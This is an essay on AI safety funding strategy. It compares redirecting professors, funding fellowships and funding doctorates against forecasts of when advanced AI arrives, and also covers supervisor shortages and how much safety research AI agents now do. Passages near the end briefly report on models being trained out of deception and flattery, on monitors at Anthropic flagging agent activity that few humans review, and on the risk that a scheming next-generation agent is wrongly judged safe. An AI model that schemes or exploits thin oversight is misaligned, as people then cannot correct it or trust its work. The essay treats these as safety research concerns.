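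The argument is much weaker against fellowships. A fellowship has to be 1.5 times as good as redirection if two years remain, but only 1.1 times as good if six remain. Nobody knows the other three quantities anywhere near that precisely. Uncertainty about how many ordinary scientists a professor is worth, for example, matters more than the difference in lag at any of these dates.

### How long the lags really are

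Five years is about right for finishing a doctorate, although *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* gives a range of three to seven years depending on the country. But the lag ends when a student first does useful research, and many students publish well before they graduate. If a student does useful work from the third year on, at half the rate of a graduate, a doctorate provides the equivalent of 2.5 years of a graduate's work when T is six, 6.5 when T is ten, and still nothing when T is two.

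An established researcher may need more than six months to get a result. Scott Aaronson took up to six months to get one and David Duvenaud's team took up to 16, and both men were on leave from their universities.

No study seems to have measured the lag for professors who stay at their universities. Their grants already commit them to other work, and their students are partway through theses on other topics. Applying for new funding also takes time, and the Alignment Project announced its winners about seven months after opening its call. A professor who then needs new doctoral students may have to wait for the next round of admissions, and the students need time to learn the subject.

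A two-year lag is therefore plausible for a professor who has to do all this. That would leave no useful time if T is two, four years if T is six and eight years if T is ten, always less than a fellow would have. Redirection is faster than a fellowship mainly for people who can put their current work aside, or whose methods and students already suit a safety problem.

Short placements could help such people. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a new Anthropic Residency, which pays established technical leaders to do research at the company for six weeks to six months. That avoids the long wait for a grant, though a professor still has to find someone to cover teaching and supervision.

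The estimate of one year for a fellow to start producing useful research could be too long or too short. Some fellows produce useful research during the fellowship, as the Anthropic fellows who studied subliminal learning did. A commenter on *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* (Leong, 2022) had the impression that many top safety researchers did good work almost immediately or after about a year. But people who became top researchers were probably quick learners, and an ordinary fellow may need a second placement before doing anything useful.

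A new programme adds its own delay. Leong gives the example of a local AI safety group that takes two years to develop good activities and two more to grow, then runs for five years. Its members take five years to become capable researchers and then do five years of effective research, for a total of nineteen years. The first members would be useful much earlier, but most of the benefit comes late. Leong concludes that the critical time for recruitment may come well before the critical time for research.

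A funder can avoid most of the start-up time by paying for more places at a fellowship that already runs well. This is harder with redirection, which has fewer established programmes. Arkose spent years learning how to approach researchers and has closed, so anyone offering similar calls would have to rebuild much of what it had.

### Persuasion takes time as well

The six-month lag also applies only to researchers who have already agreed to move. Leong admits that funders could target established researchers when time is short, but expects this to be harder because younger people have more time to get involved and tend to be more open to new ideas. Aaronson, for example, moved seventeen years after he first got to know people who worried about AI risk.

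A programme that contacts professors out of the blue therefore has a range of lags. Suppose it approaches 100 professors. Two start useful safety research after six months, and another four take three years longer to decide, so their lag is 3.5 years. The 100 approaches produce 3 years of research if T is two, 21 if T is six and 45 if T is ten. The four who take longer contribute nothing in the first case, about half the research in the second and more than half in the third.

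If advanced AI is likely to arrive soon, a funder who wants to redirect researchers should look for those who are already persuaded but need money, a problem to work on or a colleague to work with, though they are also the most likely to move without help. Like student groups, broad outreach to undecided professors depends on having more time.

Adding years of persuasion to the professor's lag but none to the fellow's would be unfair, because most fellows have also spent time reading about AI risk, talking to friends about it or taking a course before they apply. From a funder's point of view, an applicant to MATS and a professor who asks for a safety grant have both mostly decided to work on safety already.

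Established researchers may also become quicker to persuade, because progress in AI seems to influence them more than recruiters do. If AI advances dramatically in the next year, more professors will probably be willing to switch to safety, but they will have less time to do anything useful.

### Advice to university groups

*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* recommends that the students who run these groups focus on graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute meaningfully within two to three years. It recommends selective training for highly skilled people and small gatherings for those who know the subject well, rather than large events. It also suggests that students with technical skills who can't contribute to technical safety within three years consider AI governance, where they would need to learn less before contributing.

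The advice also covers professors. Organisers can send them funding opportunities, invite them to speak and hold faculty panels, then talk to the participants one by one. If a professor doesn't answer emails, organisers should consider going to their office hours. A visit takes little effort and may work better than an email from a stranger, but nobody has published results. The advice also recommended referring interested professors to Arkose, which closed within months.

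Favouring graduate students is compatible with the case against doctorates, because the five-year lag applies to people who have yet to begin one. A third-year doctoral student in machine learning can already run experiments, and might start a safety project within a few months if the supervisor agrees. That lag is close to a redirected professor's, and the student has most of a career ahead.

One commenter thought the advice exaggerated the advantage of graduate students. The commenter wrote that some of the field's best research has often come from relative newcomers to it, and that over two years an undergraduate will often seem the better prospect. The first point only weakly supports the second, because a graduate student who is new to safety also lacks experience in it. But as the organiser who wrote the advice replied, undergraduates are easier to get involved, and a higher chance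 of success can make up for a somewhat longer lag.

Another commenter regretted starting a safety club at college because it took time from learning to do research, which turned out to be more valuable. The advice itself tells organisers with impactful research to protect their time for it. Funders rarely see that training newcomers takes time away from research in this way, since the people who recruit students are often promising newcomers themselves.

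This advice still includes writing down how the group works and training a successor, partly because advanced AI could take longer than expected and a group that has shut down is hard to restart. Five years is long enough for some undergraduates to start doing research, although a commenter on Leong's post wrote in June 2022 that recruiting them would not matter at all if human-level AI was five years away. A student finishing their second year at the time could have graduated in 2024, gone straight into a fellowship and done two years of research by now.

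### What forecasters expect now

The shortest prominent timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than have the world's best human team with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

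Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to and guessed that AI causes around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple extrapolations then put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 figure, the median date is February 2027.

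That model had just been badly wrong. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November, and its makers haven't settled on an explanation. Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should get shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody intervenes to slow development.

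The philosopher Toby Ord expects a longer wait, and said in a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that transformative AI is likely a decade away.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates. In April and May the institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other forecasting questions, gave the same chance and a median of 2047. Experts put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25% if it happens before 2100 at all, which implies roughly a 20% chance overall (0.8 × 0.25).

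Part of the gap arises because the questions differ. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could take over safety research years before it met that standard in every occupation.

The panel also answered six months before METR's report, and its near-term forecasts were already looking slow. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the past 18 months of progress most, and that experts underestimated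 it too. These errors are a good reason to give the panel's dates less weight, though someone can underestimate progress over the next year and still be right about 2050.

The table treats each forecast as the deadline and applies the same assumed lags as before, counting from the end of 2026. For Lifland and colleagues' forecast, it uses the end of 2027.

| Forecast | T | Redirected researcher | Fellow | Doctoral student |
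|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ord | 10 | 9.5 | 9 | 5 |
| Superforecasters | 21 | 20.5 | 20 | 16 |
| Experts | 24 | 23.5 | 23 | 19 |

If advanced AI arrives when the panel expects, even doctorates provide about four-fifths as much useful time as redirection. With one year left, redirection's advantage over fellowships is at its largest under the formula, but redirection yields only six months of work. A funder who is sure of that date would probably do better to support people who are already doing safety research. Jurkovic wants most nontechnical people in AI safety to work for a pause or a marked slowdown within 6–12 months. He recommends that technical people outside the AI companies measure AI progress and investigate incidents, which some established researchers could start doing quickly.

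Forecasts also change faster than anyone can train a researcher. In early 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a 38% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all remote jobs by the end of 2026, which hasn't happened. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* reports that forecasters mostly moved to later dates during 2025. In its data, everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. In those months, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. A funder that closed and reopened its doctoral scholarships with each revision would waste a lot of money.

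### Why a spread of dates favours a mixture

Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for the whole range of credible dates, and that this matters most for how they divide the work among themselves. Suppose a funder gives a 40% chance that the deadline is two years away, 30% that it is six and 30% that it is ten. A redirected researcher would then have an expected 5.1 useful years, a fellow 4.6 and a doctoral student 1.8.

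A mixture makes sense because each route gets worse as it grows. The first redirection grants go to the professors who are keenest on safety work and best suited to it, and later grants go to people who are less so. Fellowships run out of strong applicants and good mentors. Uncertainty alone wouldn't justify a mixture. If the routes were equally good on the other three quantities and didn't get worse with more spending, the whole budget should go to redirection because 5.1 is the largest number.

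To see how this works, assume that the first $1 million is equally productive on every route, apart from the lag, and that each further $1 million on the same route is 20% less productive than the one before. A funder with $10 million should then divide it like this:

| Deadline | Redirection | Fellowships | Doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 2 years away | $6 million | $4 million | $0 |
| Certainly 6 years away | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |
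| Certainly 10 years away | $4 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Uncertain (40%, 30%, 30%) | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |

The arrival date of advanced AI makes surprisingly little difference to the split between redirection and fellowships, but it matters more for doctorates. A funder who is uncertain about the date and has an extra $1 million beyond the original $10 million should spend it on doctorates. If doctorates were twice as productive as assumed here, that funder would also give them $2 million of the original $10 million, but a funder who was certain that advanced AI would arrive in two years would still give them nothing.

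Money may do more good if advanced AI arrives at some dates than at others, so the probability of each date isn't the only consideration. Forethought compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argues that people who can do direct work immediately should probably focus on the earliest date, when fewer others will be ready and the risk of AI taking over is greater. But funders can do more if the date is around 2035, because by 2027 they would have little time to train and settle in new researchers and would struggle to spend large sums well. Researchers trained early can also go on to mentor others. Forethought presents this as a rough note, but if it is right, a philanthropist should spend more on training than the probabilities alone suggest, while an established researcher deciding what to do next year should act as if time is short.

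Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback. Grants for people who can start now are fast enough, and fellowships are a reasonable fallback. Doctorates for newcomers are useful only if there is more time, but this is less of a problem if they are a small part of the budget than if they are the whole strategy.

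People who expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 often want to delay them. Lifland and colleagues call for companies to pause together and for an international agreement to follow. If that worked, T might grow from one year to five or ten, and the safety field would need many more researchers to make use of the extra time. A funder that pays for a campaign to pause AI therefore has a reason to keep training people, even if it expects them to be too late without a pause.

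## How far new researchers depend on senior supervisors, and what AI assistants change

A fellow usually needs to learn from someone like a professor, but comparing the cost of the two treats them as substitutes. If the field has more newcomers than its senior people can guide, adding an established researcher also makes training newcomers more effective, so the two routes are complements as much as alternatives.

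### What employers told MATS

The main evidence of a shortage comes from MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 people for MATS Research, mostly founders, team leads, hiring managers and funders from AI companies, safety organisations, think tanks and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical safety.

Interviewees said there were many talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Even an organisation with money to spare can't fix this quickly, because each senior researcher can guide only so many people before the guidance gets worse. Organisations therefore become extremely selective and hire people who need almost no supervision, typically experienced researchers who can choose their own direction. When judging candidates, employers trust their own experience of working with them, or a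 strong reference from a colleague they respect, more than interviews or publications.

Some of the larger organisations had room for more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from adding them, so another supervisor would make no difference there.

MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study", and doesn't report how many of the 23 mentioned the shortage. Employers in most industries would also rather hire people who need no training, so part of the complaint isn't specific to AI safety. MATS has an interest in some of the findings, since employers who rely on references from known safety researchers have a reason to value fellowships like its own. But the main finding, that employers can't absorb juniors, is more believable because it is awkward for an organisation that trains them. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, research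 by BlueDot also found a need for more senior people.

### When another supervisor is worth more than another student

Suppose 100 senior researchers can each supervise four juniors, or 400 in total. Suppose also that a senior researcher produces one unit of useful research a year, a supervised junior half a unit, and an unsupervised junior a tenth of a unit. These numbers are invented, because nobody has published a measurement of supervision capacity.

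If there are 600 juniors, 200 of them have no supervisor. One more senior researcher contributes their own work and improves that of four juniors, which adds

1 + 4 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 2.6 units

One more junior has nobody to guide them and adds 0.1. The senior researcher is worth 26 juniors.

If there are only 300 juniors, the supervisors have room for another 100. One more junior then adds 0.5 units, while one more senior researcher has nobody to guide and adds 1, so the senior researcher is worth two juniors. Counting the time that supervision takes changes the results only slightly. If each junior uses up a tenth of a supervisor's year, a senior researcher is worth 22 juniors when supervisors are full and 2.5 when they have room.

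A funder has to weigh these figures against the cost. In the earlier comparison, the professor's grant cost about ten times as much as the MATS place. At those prices, and ignoring how long each person stays in the field, the funder should pay for the professor if juniors are waiting for supervisors, and otherwise for more juniors.

It isn't clear which situation AI safety is in. If a fifth of the 600 technical researchers in the 2025 count can supervise, they have room for 480 juniors, including those they already guide. That is far fewer than the 2,000 or more people expected to finish fellowships in 2026. But if the field has 3,000 people, in line with Qureshi's estimate, a fifth of them could guide 2,400, although some would be policy specialists. Many fellowships also leave places empty, so some supervisors are free but haven't found an applicant they want. Judging by the interviews,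 a shortage is more likely than not, at least in technical research, but it won't affect every organisation.

Training also produces supervisors eventually. If one in five of the 400 guided juniors can guide others after three years, the field gains 80 supervisors and its capacity rises from 400 to 720. Redirecting 80 professors who supervise equally well in the same time would be remarkable. But a funder who expects human research to stop mattering within three years would get nothing from the 80 newly trained supervisors, and should care only about people who can supervise now.

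### Whether a redirected professor fills the gap

Much of a supervisor's work is the same in any branch of machine learning. A good supervisor narrows an overambitious project and tells a student when to give up. Interviewees told MATS that the most essential skill, and the hardest to teach, is research taste, which means finding promising directions, keeping projects to a sensible scope and setting priorities without constant guidance.

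A professor of computer vision can already scope a project and set priorities, but may not be able to find promising directions in safety. Someone new to the field may not know which problems bear on catastrophic risk, and may not notice when a student's otherwise good project has no bearing on it.

Poor judgement by the professor could remove most of the benefit. Suppose the professor's own safety research is worth half a unit a year instead of one, and juniors under their guidance produce 0.2 units instead of 0.5. When four juniors are waiting for a supervisor, the professor then adds 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.9 units, nine times what another unsupervised junior would add. A professor who costs ten times as much as a junior is then no longer the better use of money.

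Professors also tend to supervise their own doctoral students. If four of those students follow their professor into safety, the field gains five people, but the 200 waiting juniors still have no supervisor. To help them, the professor would have to mentor on a fellowship or hire former fellows as doctoral students and postdocs. A funder could make this a condition of the grant.

References are another difficulty. Employers told MATS that ordinary academic recommendations are nearly useless because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A well-trained student of a newly redirected professor could therefore still struggle to get a job in safety. One suggestion MATS collected is for mentors to write a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. Professors could fill in the same form, but employers would have to hire some of a professor's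 students before they knew how much to trust that professor's scores.

Joint supervision would deal with much of this. The professor could teach students to run experiments and write papers, while an experienced safety researcher helps choose the problems and later vouches for the students. If advising a professor takes half as much time as guiding one junior, a safety researcher who could guide four juniors could advise eight professors instead. If each professor has four students, that makes 32 juniors. Even if advising a professor takes as long as guiding a junior, the total is 16.

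Professors can do less to prepare people for jobs applying safety research to commercial AI models. Engineers in these jobs have to reduce harmful outputs, for example, without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Interviewees said people can't learn this outside the leading AI companies, and the work takes software skills that usually come from years in industry. The companies mostly give these jobs to their own engineers, which also moves experienced people into safety at no cost to philanthropists.

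### Managers and former fellows

Research managers can share the work of supervision, and they don't have to be professors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that they are particularly hard to find, although a great research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. A manager can keep a project on schedule and sort out practical problems while the senior researcher judges the ideas. If this halves the time a senior researcher spends on each junior, they can guide eight juniors instead of four. In the example, the manager adds 1.6 units when juniors are waiting for supervision, compared with 2.6 for another senior researcher, and adds nothing when no juniors are waiting.

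Former fellows are familiar with the safety problems and may already be known to employers. Some, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, already mentor others. Most have much less experience running a group than a professor, so they are probably best at guiding one or two people on problems close to their own.

Interviewees said a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision, so some organisations wanted longer assessments. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates but produce less research. These trials help employers find people who need little guidance, but don't provide guidance to those who need more.

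### What employers expect AI to change

The people MATS interviewed expected that within two to five years, organisations would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work. They thought research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems would become more important. Technical organisations now mostly want people who can run experiments quickly within an existing research programme. But most interviewees expected that people who create new lines of research would become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day work.

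These expectations favour established researchers, who have spent years choosing what to study, over newcomers who would have started by running other people's experiments. A reader of the findings worried that jobs for people with new research ideas might never appear. MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked its 2024 predictions but thought they had been right in direction. It also said that most organisations begin with one person's new idea, which everyone else develops. Unless that changes, there could still be few jobs for original thinkers even if the need for them grows.

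Interviewees also said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior engineers do, because they notice when an AI has designed a program badly and correct it. Junior engineers often accept the code and build something that someone else later has to rewrite.

Hiring at Anthropic has moved in the direction the interviewees expected. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents working interactively with employees worked six hours for every hour the employees did. Hiring managers increasingly emphasised autonomy and judgement over technical expertise in a subject, which may be a disadvantage for professors whose main asset is specialised knowledge. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, juniors fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and about a third of machine learning managers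 said AI had led them to hire fewer people.

Juniors' share of Anthropic's technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, but the company also tripled in size in a year. If the technical staff tripled too, the number of juniors doubled. The figures cover all technical staff, so safety teams may differ. Anthropic also sells the agents, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing shortly before an expected stock market listing.

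AI could make the shortage of supervisors worse, because agents need supervision too. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention now limits how much Anthropic gets from its agents. Even nontechnical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that automatic monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. A senior researcher with a few spare hours may check more of the agents' work instead of taking on another junior researcher.

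### How much safety research agents do

Agents do best on safety problems with a score to improve. In April 2026, Anthropic gave nine agents an open-ended problem, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. After 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, they had closed 97% of the performance gap the project targeted. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week.

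*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI agents with people who had more experience than a typical newcomer. The agents tried to train ten faults, including deception and flattery, out of small models without making the models less capable. For seven of these faults, 28 safety researchers also proposed methods. Each researcher had worked in technical safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They each had up to eight hours to develop an idea.

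The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction. They cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours allowed would cost $960, excluding the computing needed to train the models, which is less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

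The comparison favours the agents, which tested about 150 methods for each fault and learned from the results, while the researchers had to submit an idea without trying it. The highest of 150 imprecise scores will also be partly due to luck. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years in safety, which makes them closer to former fellows than to professors, so the result is weak evidence about the value of senior judgement. It does suggest that newcomers shouldn't plan a career around raising scores on existing safety tests.

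Human researchers contribute more when there is no benchmark yet to score the work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined how people direct agents that create new benchmarks, and found that humans still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. This is compatible with the findings of Chen and colleagues, whose agents started with benchmarks that people had already chosen. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues that agents are well suited to running alignment experiments, but that choosing what to measure is closer to theory and harder to automate, because it is hard to tell whether the work is making progress. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the LessWrong contributor frmsaul (2026) suggests that handing measurable tasks to AI could free researchers to work out which dangers matter and design new measures of them.

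Agents have done worse when they had to judge for themselves what good research looks like. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two attempts to get agents to write papers good enough for NeurIPS. Expert reviewers rejected both papers, partly because the agents had relied on small artificial datasets or hand-picked examples. The agents' own reviews were more generous, mostly recommending a weak rejection, which gave the agents little reason to start again.

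Two papers are not much evidence, and agents' judgement is improving quickly. When Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects, Claude's choice held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web. *rTaste* (2026) notes that earlier in 2026, METR found no evidence that any of four leading companies relied on agents to set research agendas. But Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February, although people still set the overall direction.

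Relying on agents is most dangerous where people can't easily check the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in which people and agents together estimate the probability that the next, more capable agent is not scheming, with people delegating more of the research each generation. If people lack the judgement to find a mistake in the estimate, they may release a dangerous system believing it is safe. This is a reason to want experienced researchers even if agents do nearly all the experiments, provided their experience helps them recognise such mistakes.

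### Whether AI can stand in for a supervisor

AI may also let newcomers do advanced work sooner, which would make them less dependent on supervisors. Chen worked on the alignment study through Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the agents tested 1,601 methods, far more than a fellow could have tried by hand. But a co-author works at Anthropic, so the study doesn't show what a fellow could do with agents but no experienced colleague.

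Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers broader evidence from about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming agent. In comparable sessions, novices achieved their goal, with firm evidence such as a passed test, 15% of the time, while people with intermediate knowledge or better did so 28–33% of the time. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a newcomer who has learned the basics may get nearly as much from AI as an expert.

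Expertise here means knowledge of the task at hand, so an experienced engineer using an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. By the same reasoning, a professor in their first month of research on deception might be a novice, while a fellow who has studied it for six months might not. That makes the professor's advantage smaller than the MATS interviews suggest, at least at first.

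However, Claude judged people's expertise by reading the sessions, and people whose work went well may have looked more expert than they were. The study also measured whether people achieved their goal, but not whether the goal was worth pursuing or whether the code needed rewriting later, which are the things interviewees said juniors get wrong.

Newcomers who rely on AI might also fail to develop judgement. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) warns that people who can hand any research question to an AI may lose their overview of a field and their feel for which questions are difficult or valuable. Established researchers already have some of that feel, at least in their old subject, while newcomers have to acquire it. But a newcomer who can test ten ideas in the time one used to take will see many more fail, and may learn faster as a result.

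The earlier example shows how much depends on whether AI mainly helps newcomers or experts. The table is based on the assumption that 200 juniors are waiting for a supervisor.

| Effect of AI | One more senior researcher adds | One more junior adds | Juniors needed to match one senior researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 0.1 | 26 |
| A junior without a supervisor produces 0.4 units instead of 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
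| A senior researcher produces 3 units instead of 1 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 46 |
| Both | 3.4 | 0.4 | 8.5 |

If a senior researcher costs ten times as much as a junior one, AI that mainly helps juniors makes them the better value, even while they wait for supervisors. Redirecting established researchers becomes more attractive than before if AI mainly helps senior researchers instead.

A fellowship could test which is closer to the truth by randomly assigning some fellows an extra hour a week with a mentor and giving the rest additional AI use of the same value. Safety researchers could then rate the fellows' projects without knowing who was in which group. If the fellows with more AI use did just as well, funders could expand training without first finding more supervisors.
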